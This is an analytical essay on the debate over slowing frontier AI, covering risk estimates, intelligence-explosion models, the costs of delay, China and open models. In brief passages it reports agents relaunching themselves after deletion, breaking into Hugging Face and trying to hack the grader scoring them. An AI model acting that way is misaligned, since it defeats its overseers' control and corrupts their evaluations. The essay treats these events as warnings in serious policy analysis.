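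Constantin reports that Ng, in his statement to the US Senate forum in December 2023, estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction at roughly one in 10 million over a century. Christiano thinks that without a slowdown there is a one in three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year. They are estimating different events, but that could not account for most of the gap between their estimates.

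Experience can't support a number as small as Ng's. If something has never happened in *n* centuries, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence only that its probability is below about 3/*n* per century. To show in this way that the probability is below one in 10 million, people would need to have lived safely alongside advanced AI for 30 million centuries, or three billion years.

A well-tested physical model can justify a very low estimate of risk. Astronomers can say that a civilisation-ending asteroid impact is very unlikely this century because they have counted craters and tracked the orbits of nearly all the largest asteroids that come near the Earth. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million per century. Ng's figure for AI is a tenth of that, although nobody has a comparable survey of the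 ways an AI system could go wrong.

Ng might instead reason from a chain of unlikely steps. Suppose extinction requires seven steps, each with a probability of one in ten. If they are independent, the probability that all seven happen is one in 10 million. But they probably aren't independent, since an AI capable enough to escape its developers is more likely to succeed at the later steps. If the other six steps each had a probability of one half once the first had happened, the probability of all seven would be one in 640.

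Ng's whole argument could also be wrong. If he allows a 1 percent chance of that, and puts the risk in that case at one in a thousand, the overall risk is at least one in 100,000, a hundred times his estimate. To defend his estimate, he would need to be more certain about the future of AI than almost anyone is about any new technology.

Ng may have meant only that the risk of extinction is negligible. A low figure is reasonable, because extinction means that everyone dies, and many terrible outcomes fall short of that. But the precise figure matters to policy. With eight billion people alive, a one in 10 million chance of extinction over a century corresponds to 800 expected deaths, while a one in 10,000 chance corresponds to 800,000. At the higher figure, Ng might still be right to rank AI's engineering risks above extinction, but it would be much harder to dismiss extinction as science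 fiction.

The two kinds of risk that Ng separates also overlap. Constantin points out that a single paragraph of the EU's AI Act lists both the practical harms that Ng wants to prioritise and the loss of control that he dismisses, including models that copy themselves. In July, OpenAI's agents wrote programs that relaunched themselves after deletion. This was a small loss of control, though LeCun can also fairly call it an engineering failure.

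### How fast people and organisations change

Narayanan and Kapoor do not need AI to be weak. They set out their view in an April 2025 essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*:

1. A technology transforms society only when people and organisations put it to use.
2. Putting it to use means changing laws, professions, habits and ways of working, and people change those slowly.
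3. Better models do not remove most of these obstacles.
4. So the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organisational change than on the pace of progress in capability.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, meaning one that people can use and govern like earlier technologies, such as electricity and the internet, rather than something like a separate species. Readers misunderstood the word often enough that Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it does not mean mundane or predictable. They also warned that readers who had adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it.

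Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), the three explain that they regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take the automation of AI research seriously enough to test for it, but they question how it is usually measured. Most such tests use tasks with answers that a computer can check, where models have improved very fast, and the researchers see "a growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

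Medicine illustrates the argument. An AI might design promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. People who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly tend to overlook the trials, while those who want to protect existing institutions tend to treat them as settling the question. Kapoor and colleagues would rather ask how to make trials faster. They think many critics who want to slow AI down share the industry enthusiasts' mistaken assumption that capability alone will determine what happens to society.

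Narayanan applies this reasoning to AI companies in a later note about a chart of how much of its own research Anthropic has automated. He distinguishes between delegating a task to AI, automating the task, automating the whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress), and he thinks people move too easily from one to the next. He cites software development as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code for many teams, but they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. He expects humans to keep the work that falls between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential.

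He adds that in science generally, individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everybody uses similar models and their ideas converge. He thinks the agents might soon overcome their failure to write acceptable papers, so his argument does not depend on it.

One of two good replies is that sufficiently capable AI could weaken the obstacles to its own adoption. *The Coming Acceleration*, from the American think tank AEI, accepts that steam engines, electricity and the internet took decades to spread, but suggests that self-improving AI could cut this to years. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human ability. In that case, theahura argues, AI could also do the managing and reorganising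 that slows firms down today. This seems right about many office jobs but less convincing about courts, hospitals and voters. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, which distinguishes improvements in models from their wider effects, suggests that better capabilities may do less to overcome many of the barriers than people assume.

The other reply is that slow adoption delays the benefits of AI and the loss of jobs, but offers little protection against an accident inside an AI company. OpenAI had not even released the models that broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan accepts something close to this. He regards the human bottleneck as essential for keeping control of AI, and says that control could break under "full RSI", in which a closed loop of machines improves itself. He and Amodei both fear the closed loop, so their disagreement depends a good deal on how near it is.

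### Whether AI can speed up its own progress

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that a machine can't simply make itself more intelligent without limit, because intelligence depends on a body, an environment and the tools and knowledge of a whole civilisation. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since scientists use their discoveries to build better instruments and computers. But he thought important discoveries had continued at a roughly steady rate, even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially, because the remaining problems get harder.

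Today's version names the scarce resources:

1. AI progress requires computing power, data and experiments as well as researchers.
2. Automating AI research multiplies the researchers but not the rest.
3. Each improvement is harder to find than the last.
4. So progress may speed up for a while, but it will soon run short of something other than researchers.

In the most detailed reply, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research but the number of chips stayed fixed. Science as a whole is a poor guide to this case because a discovery in physics doesn't create more physicists, whereas a discovery that makes AI software twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. The automated researchers then look for the next discovery, which will take more work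 to find.

Growth speeds up only if doubling the efficiency again takes less than twice as much work. Economists write this as

growth rate of *A* = constant × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *A* is the efficiency of the software and *R* is the research effort. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help, and β measures how quickly problems get harder as the software improves. On a fixed stock of chips, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the ratio *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. In words, *r* is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

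Here is what that means if the first doubling takes a year, using invented numbers and taking λ as 1:

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | *r* | Length of successive doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 1.7 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| Twice as much | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 3 times as much | 0.6 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

With *r* at 1.7, any number of further doublings would fit within four years, until progress reached some physical limit. With *r* at 0.6, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. But a low *r* does not rule out a burst of progress at the beginning. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can do all AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. Showing that *r* is below 1 is therefore only partly reassuring, because it shows only that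 the burst would fade.

To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In image recognition, one of their examples, the computing power needed to run the best systems at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, so *r* is probably above 1.

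This estimate leaves out the growing computing power that researchers had for their experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* allows for this, using relative growth rates of 1.1 for software, 0.85 for researchers and 1.3 for computing power. If researchers are the only input counted, *r* is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. If computing power provides two thirds of the research input and researchers one third, the combined input grew at about 1.15, and *r* falls to just under 1. If the supply of chips then stops growing, only the researchers' third can grow, which cuts the effective *r* to roughly 0.3. The same history can therefore support an explosion or rule it out, depending on how much of the software progress one attributes to computing power.

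The disagreement therefore depends partly on how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a standard economic formula in which adding researchers helps less and less unless the supply of chips also grows, and vice versa. With a plausible setting (a parameter ρ of −0.2), even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about 30 times. If both inputs have equal weight, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32, and a thousand times as many researchers would yield a speed-up of only about ten. Even with this limit, software progress that takes a year at today's pace could take as little as 12 days.

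Eth and Davidson also consider that each new generation of AI could take months to train. They reply that better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power needed for training and experiments, and could continue to do so. Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, a research fellow at the research group Forethought, discuss a difficulty with this reply in *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Some breakthroughs show their benefits only at large scale, such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Automated researchers with only enough computing power for small experiments might try such an idea, see little benefit and drop it.

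Data may be the more serious obstacle. People get good at most jobs by practising them, and AI companies have no record of most of that practice. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of worked examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Davidson looked for bottlenecks of this kind and concluded that they would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

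AI can also generate some of its own training data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. It adds that Davidson expects AI to learn soon from far less data, since humans show that this is possible. However, running a hospital has no equivalent of the rule that determines who has won a chess game.

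AI research may be closer to chess. Patel argues that computers can check many of its measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters a new video game. The researcher Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is defining a measure that a model can't game. Patel responded with a study he had paid for, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, but the data had improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter it and generate more. If that holds, automated researchers could do the same, at least for the first stage of training. The study provides less evidence about the skills that people learn on the job.

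Companies already use AI to speed up their research, but full recursive self-improvement has not begun and, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, is not inevitable. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one year, compared with the pace of previous years. It attributed 80 percent of the acceleration, or about 0.8 of the extra year, to AI help with writing code. METR stressed that the estimate was uncertain, and *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. The estimate suggests that AI help makes a difference, but it can't show whether *r* is above 1, because a single speed-up is compatible with every row of the table above.

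Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) that the evidence for a loop running on a fixed pool of chips and data is too thin to justify much confidence. He puts the chance of such a loop within three years at 10 to 20 percent. Patel summarises his view as about a 20 percent chance, before 2029, of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who debates him, puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50 percent and thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to automate all of AI research during 2027.

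Erdil has long expected obstacles that nobody has listed yet. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes an earlier conversation between him and Matthew Barnett, another forecaster. Erdil took models' failures at simple planning puzzles as signs of deep gaps. He suspected that more bottlenecks would emerge as old ones fell, and thought that AI needed a new approach, not just larger models. Barnett expected more computing power and data to fix most of these failures, and thought only a few major abilities were still missing. Models have improved enormously since then, which supports Barnett's view of those puzzles. This doesn't refute Erdil, because he predicted that new difficulties would replace the old ones, and the gap between models' performance on checkable and open-ended work could be one of them.

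Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than Patel had expected. Neither thinks the difference between 20 and 50 percent matters much for what society should do now, and both say society needs a plan for AI and does not yet have one.

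## The case that a slowdown would fail or do harm

People who take the danger of AI seriously can still oppose a slowdown. Erdil does not rule out an intelligence explosion before 2029, but in his conversation with Patel he explains why he thinks it is too early to pause. Some people think a slowdown would cause more deaths than it prevented. Others expect companies and governments to cheat, or fear that whoever enforced the slowdown would gain too much power. Some researchers object because they think the proposed slowdowns are much too small.

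### What a delay would cost people alive today

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, the forecaster Matthew Barnett (2026) argues for speeding up AI progress because it would bring billions of living people better medicine and greater prosperity, which a delay would deny them. He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would not accept a ten-year delay that cut it by only one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die of disease and old age.

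These two cases are far apart, and most real proposals fall somewhere between them. A simple calculation shows where the line is if only people alive today count. Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone if developers go at full speed, and *q* the chance after a delay of *T* years spent on safety work. Let *c* be the share of people lost in each year of waiting, which includes those whom AI would have cured and the yearly risk of some other catastrophe. Waiting leaves more people alive if

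(1 − *cT*) × (1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 10 percent, faster AI would save 0.5 percent of the world's people each year, and other catastrophes add a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. Then *c* is 0.6 percent.

| Length of delay | Share of people lost by waiting | AI risk must fall from 10% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| 2 years | 1.2% | 8.9% |
| 10 years | 6% | 4.3% |
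| 20 years | 12% | No reduction is enough |

A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by only about half a percentage point, but a 20-year delay would do more harm than good even if it eliminated the risk.

Real death rates give similar results. About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 percent of humanity. Even if AI could immediately prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. A decade's delay would cost some 620 million lives at the present rate. That is fewer than Barnett's figure, but reducing the risk by one point would still be far too little to justify the delay. So Barnett is right about both of his examples, and the dispute is about how much each year of delay would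 reduce the risk.

He thinks a halt would achieve very little. He argues that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it, and that a halt would interrupt that process for AI. He adds that AI models have become better at doing what users want, and he sees no evidence that their good behaviour is deceptive.

Barnett's essay dates from January 2026, six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei says those agents also tried to hack into the "grader" that was scoring them. OpenAI had not released the models involved, so the public could not have found the fault by using them. The argument from experience may favour a slower pace. Under a 60 to 90 day wait, people would keep using the released models and have longer to learn from each one before its successor arrived. One of Barnett's readers similarly argued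 that people adapt more easily to gradual change than to very fast change.

Bostrom makes a more elaborate case for speed, comparing the development of superintelligence to a risky operation on a heart patient who will die without it. Suppose people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would raise that to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400).

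That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same formula would give a limit of 33 percent. The formula also compares launching now with never launching, which hardly anyone who wants a slowdown proposes. When Bostrom allows for a delay, the best choice in his model is usually to launch at once if the risk is low and to wait months or a few years if it is high. The waits are longest when safety research makes fairly slow progress, because a short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile if progress is very slow.

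Some of these delays are as long as the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but Bostrom would put the delay at a different point. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to build it quickly and then pause before using it widely. This assumes a company could keep the system safely contained while studying it, which is hard to take for granted after July's events. Bostrom also says his models do not by themselves imply any particular policy.

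Both Bostrom and Barnett leave future generations out of these calculations. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom had argued that future generations outweigh everything else, since a surviving humanity might spread through space and support an enormous number of lives. Barnett replies that an AI that destroyed humanity, unlike an asteroid, could go on to build a civilisation of its own, so he calls the outcome a catastrophe of replacement. His reply works only if an AI civilisation would be worth about as much as a human one, and many people would say it was not, even if they have never thought about space settlement.

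Nobody has measured how much protection a year of safety research provides. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model around this unknown, in which an AI company divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan takes many of the inputs from the AI Futures Project, including a 75 percent chance of irreversibly losing control of AI if development goes at full speed.

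In one policy, the company first spends all its computing power on safety, then repeats the development it would have done anyway. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for research that would otherwise have taken half, and can use the rest to keep building protection. If safety research is just productive enough for this policy to meet the model's limits on risk and delay, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have had from AI over five years, including all of the value in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, 7.5 months of it is enough and the five-year loss is 4.1 percent.

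The 75 percent figure is a judgement, and Barnett would reject it. But to anyone who thinks the danger is close to that large, the losses from a delay look modest.

A forum post, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880, on the grounds that AI will eventually drive nearly all economic growth. One reader replied that even if AI stopped getting more intelligent in 2027, growth would still rise above 5 percent a year as people adapted it to robots and other uses. The post's writer was very sceptical of this. But the electricity comparison fits a permanent halt better than a slowdown. Dean Ball, who signed the employees' letter, says most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

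### Enforcement and China

President Trump opposes a slowdown because it would let China catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, according to TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier* (not the employees' letter of the same name). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects that this reasoning makes any restraint on companies look unpatriotic, like trying to block the Apollo programme. That is a fair criticism of the rhetoric, but it doesn't show that a country could slow down without losing its lead.

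Companies within one country face a smaller version of the same problem, and antitrust law may bar them from solving it by agreement. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggests using section 708 of the US Defense Production Act, which lets competitors make voluntary agreements under government supervision with some protection from antitrust suits. AI companies could then share safety practices, pay for independent checks and agree on delays. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks the companies don't need such agreements and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down (quoted in Hendrix 2026, *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*).

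The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving partly agrees with Sacks, though he is far more alarmed. He denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the situation is so dangerous that each company has reason to stop regardless of what the others do, and that any company that stopped would make it easier for the rest to follow. Mowshowitz was not yet convinced, but after the Hugging Face break-in he had become much less sure that Irving was wrong.

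In a race between countries, how long the leader can slow down depends on the length of its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore allows 12 months of delay on top of the 18 months that development would take at full speed, or 30 months in all. Without any safety work, the monthly risk at the end of that period would be about 57 times the permitted limit, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, that would take at least 17.2 months. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no policy could stay within both the risk limit and the delay limit.

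So a country might be able to slow down alone for about a year. Amodei hopes to lengthen that period by keeping American export controls in place, while also seeking an agreement with China.

Beijing reacted to the September proposals with hostility. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and TechRadar reports that Beijing attributed the calls to a "Cold War playbook". But Amodei had written in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and Guo may have been rejecting that description of China more than the idea of slower development. The same month, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a much smaller step than a limit on the pace of AI development,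 but the two governments evidently can agree on something. Erdil and Kokotajlo both think the United States should stop antagonising China if it will eventually need a treaty.

Whether such a treaty is possible depends partly on what each government fears. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to test the assumption that a pause must be against a state's own interest. A moratorium can be in a state's interest if it expects uncontrolled superintelligence to harm it more than geopolitical supremacy would benefit it. Two governments with that expectation would not be in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer to stop if the other did. They would mainly need a way to check that the other had stopped. Nobody yet has a reliable method, although researchers such as Miro Plueckebaum at Oxford are working on technical tools for it.

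A long halt would be much harder to verify than a short one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a plan that could last for decades. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for ten years, training an equally capable model would take about one 59,000th of the computing power, and inspectors could no longer catch cheats by watching large data centres. The plan therefore restricts research on algorithms too. The paper concedes that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

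Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Developers might carry on in secret or in less careful countries. Governments might exempt their armed forces, and so push AI research into the military. If a pause came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse a later one when they needed it. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that capabilities leap forward when it ends.

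Several of these objections are reasons to design a pause well rather than to avoid one. For example, a rule that ended on a fixed date and then let companies use all their new chips at once would produce a sudden leap, but continuing to limit the rate of progress afterwards would prevent it. Gan's policy relies on the same growth in computing power that worries Bostrom, but the company uses it to repeat the original path at the original speed, which leaves more computing power for safety.

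### Open models and concentrated power

LeCun objects to slowdowns on political as well as scientific grounds. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a handful of companies in control of AI. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants. He thinks those assistants should be as varied as newspapers, and that this is possible only if anyone can build on open models.

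*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Microsoft organised in July 2026, makes a similar argument. Willison reads it as an attempt to head off American limits on open-weight models. Its signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation, say that closed models are not inherently safe, since outsiders can't always detect when they fail. They argue that if everyone relies on a few closed models, a fault in one can affect a large part of the economy, whereas open weights let many more researchers look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. The letter's timing helped its case, because three days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its own closed, unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face.

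In its reply, Anthropic denied that it had ever sought a ban. It repeated that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than America's and that people might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says one of Amodei's aims is to restrict open-source AI, citing his support for letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests. The article compares this to drug companies designing the approval process for generic drugs so that no generic could pass.

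Both descriptions can be accurate. A test that applies equally to every frontier model bans nothing by name, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. If passing the test requires safeguards that users cannot remove, a closed model may pass while an equally capable open one fails. Such a rule would apply only above some level of capability, so it could leave weaker open models and most university research unaffected. But cheaper training would bring more researchers above that level, and a government would eventually have to decide whether to restrict them too. Amodei's supporters would have a better answer to LeCun if they said now how they would treat those researchers.

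The argument about power also applies without a slowdown. Bostrom warns that a government could build a strong system of control to enforce a pause, and move the world toward totalitarianism. Hammond fears that power could become concentrated if one company automated its research and left everyone else behind. At least in a democracy, courts and voters can restrain a licensing agency more easily than a company with an unmatched AI. LeCun doesn't expect the second danger, because he doesn't expect sudden superintelligence, so his political objection depends a good deal on his forecast.

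### The wrong harms and the wrong people in charge

The pause letter of March 2023 cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. The paper argued that large language models assemble plausible text without reference to meaning, and that developers were ignoring the drawbacks of making them larger, such as biased training data and energy use. Nine days after the letter appeared, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a statement rejecting it.

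They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they thought the letter's fear and hype about imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these recommendations and drew attention away from how companies were already exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted the law to make companies document their training data and models, and to hold them responsible for what their products do. They also disliked the idea of a pause because it let people choose only the speed of AI, not its direction.

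The statement was right that the harms it named were real and that few of them would shrink during a six-month pause. For example, training a smaller model doesn't compensate the people whose work went into it. The four were less convincing when they treated highly capable AI as a fantasy, because models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews also showed that concern about present harms need not stop someone from signing the pause letter.

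Karpf favours a slower pace but does not want Amodei or his competitors to set it. He rejects Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank supervisors, who have influence because a government can impose severe fines. Without that threat, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and failed to stop its fraud.

Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earned as much from the same investors would hardly be independent, while those who earned a fifth as much would sit beside Anthropic's staff, do similar work and eventually apply for a job there. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR, the organisation Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Sacks, who has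 little else in common with Karpf, also disputes METR's independence.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, proposes liability instead. He argues that if the government strictly enforced a rule making companies pay when their products hacked someone, they would slow themselves down to avoid ruin. Sacks also trusts liability to restrain companies, but he thinks it already does. In his view, they face "massive product-liability exposure" and customers punish unpredictable models, so he sees no need for a new approval process.

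Liability works for accidents like the one in July, where someone can identify the victims and add up the damage, but it works much less well for a catastrophe. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to avoid a small chance of causing damage far beyond what it could pay for. After a loss of control, there might also be no court to sue in. These limits are an argument for checking models before an accident as well as making companies pay for the damage afterwards.

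Amodei's November essay partly agrees with Karpf's position, because it proposes requiring evaluators by law and letting the government block dangerous models. But its five principles don't include strict liability, and a legal requirement for evaluators doesn't settle who pays them or where they work next. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who took part in a discussion that Hendrix moderated, warned that the crisis could produce "checkbox certification" instead of real oversight. A reader can share all these doubts and still think that AI should slow down, because they are objections to a particular way of slowing it.

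### Preparing society instead

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want more effort to go into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In their November 2026 essay, they call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued the year before that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so no amount of work on the model will reliably stop fraud. Email filters, banks and trained staff can do more. Similarly, software companies can use AI to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers discover them, and firms that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests.

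Resilience has a large practical advantage over a slowdown. A hospital can secure its computers without an agreement between the United States and China, and will benefit even if the danger comes from a model that nobody was supposed to build. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trying to keep dangerous capabilities in a few hands could also make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on those few never making a mistake.

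But people need time to build defences. Hammond says that defenders have had only a narrow window to prepare for open-weight versions of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills. Until recently, he notes, the human work needed to make each model meant that several months passed before the next, which gave researchers time to test it and others time to adapt. Automated research could remove that gap. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed the employees' letter, wants to use the extra time from a slowdown partly to prepare better for biological threats. For risks like these, building resilience is one of the best uses of a slowdown, and the two policies compete mainly for political attention.

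Resilience may not protect against loss of control. Society learns to withstand fraud and hacking by suffering many small attacks and improving its defences after each. An AI system that could outwit the people defending against it might not give them a second chance. Kapoor and his colleagues doubt that such a system is close, and if they are right, resilience may be enough for now. If Kokotajlo's forecast for 2027 is right, most of the defences would arrive too late.

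### Calls that ask for too little

Yudkowsky did not sign the 2023 pause letter, and he wanted far more than its signatories did. In his Time article, he called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the large chip clusters, track every chip sold and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He thought they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He and Soares still favour a treaty with no end date.

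Lifland also belongs to this group, though his demands are milder. He works for a nonprofit, not a frontier company, so his absence from the 2026 employees' letter, like Hinton's, isn't evidence that he opposes a slowdown. Treating everyone who didn't sign such letters as an opponent could misclassify some of the most determined supporters of a slowdown.

In his reply to Amodei's November essay, Lifland supports compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but doubts that they are enough. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make AI's risks very small, and he says little about international agreement. Lifland thinks safety needs many more years than the American lead allows. He would pause at once, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume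 development only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while looking for ways to slow China down.

He supports giving the government the power to block unsafe models, as Amodei proposes, but expects constant disputes over how to use it, because the science of assessing a model's risks is immature. He prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. That seems easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips, but nobody can directly observe the chance of a catastrophe. Inspectors would still have to decide which computing work counted as research.

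According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks there is a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, and wants them to pause progress in frontier algorithms until their security and alignment work is ready.

This group has some reason to distrust companies' promises. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg that each of their companies had promised to stop or pause development if certain dangers arose. OpenAI had just declared that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level in its safety rules. It locked the model down and took extra precautions, but Mowshowitz reports that the company had no interest in an extended pause and that Altman still meant to release Astra soon.

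The usual objection to proposals like Lifland's is that nobody will agree to them. This was certainly true of the two governments in 2025, but it doesn't show that the proposals are wrong, and a modest step can prepare for a larger one. Lifland welcomes Anthropic's 14-day wait partly because it gives the company practice. A better objection would be that the necessary safety research will take only one or two years. Amodei believes this because today's models have given researchers so much to study. If he is right, the United States may be able to get most of the time it needs from the lead it already has. If safety research is much less productive than he hopes, Gan's arithmetic supports Lifland, because the lead would run out before the work was done and only an agreement with China could provide the rest of the time.

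## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

Nearly everyone quoted so far chose to write an essay, give an interview or sign a letter, and people who do that may differ from colleagues who keep their views to themselves. Surveys can reach some of those colleagues. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers who answered a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle took this as a sign that unease about the pace had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

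That may well be right, but the figure doesn't show that most respondents want a pause, because "slowing or stopping" combines people who disagree strongly. Amodei, who wants a modest slowdown and calls a pause undesirable, would count towards the majority, and so would Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt. A majority of respondents also may not be a majority of researchers. Earlier surveys show how much the wording and the choice of respondents can affect the results.

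### Asking about speed

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal. Of the about 18,500 people it reached, 2,778 (15 percent) answered. AI Impacts asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate than the current one, and 38 percent a faster one. The Decoder noted that 27 percent preferred the current pace and that 15.6 percent wanted "much faster" progress, three times as many as wanted "much slower".

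AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This assumption removed the most common practical objection to a slowdown, that China or a less careful company would continue anyway. Even so, only about a third wanted slower progress.

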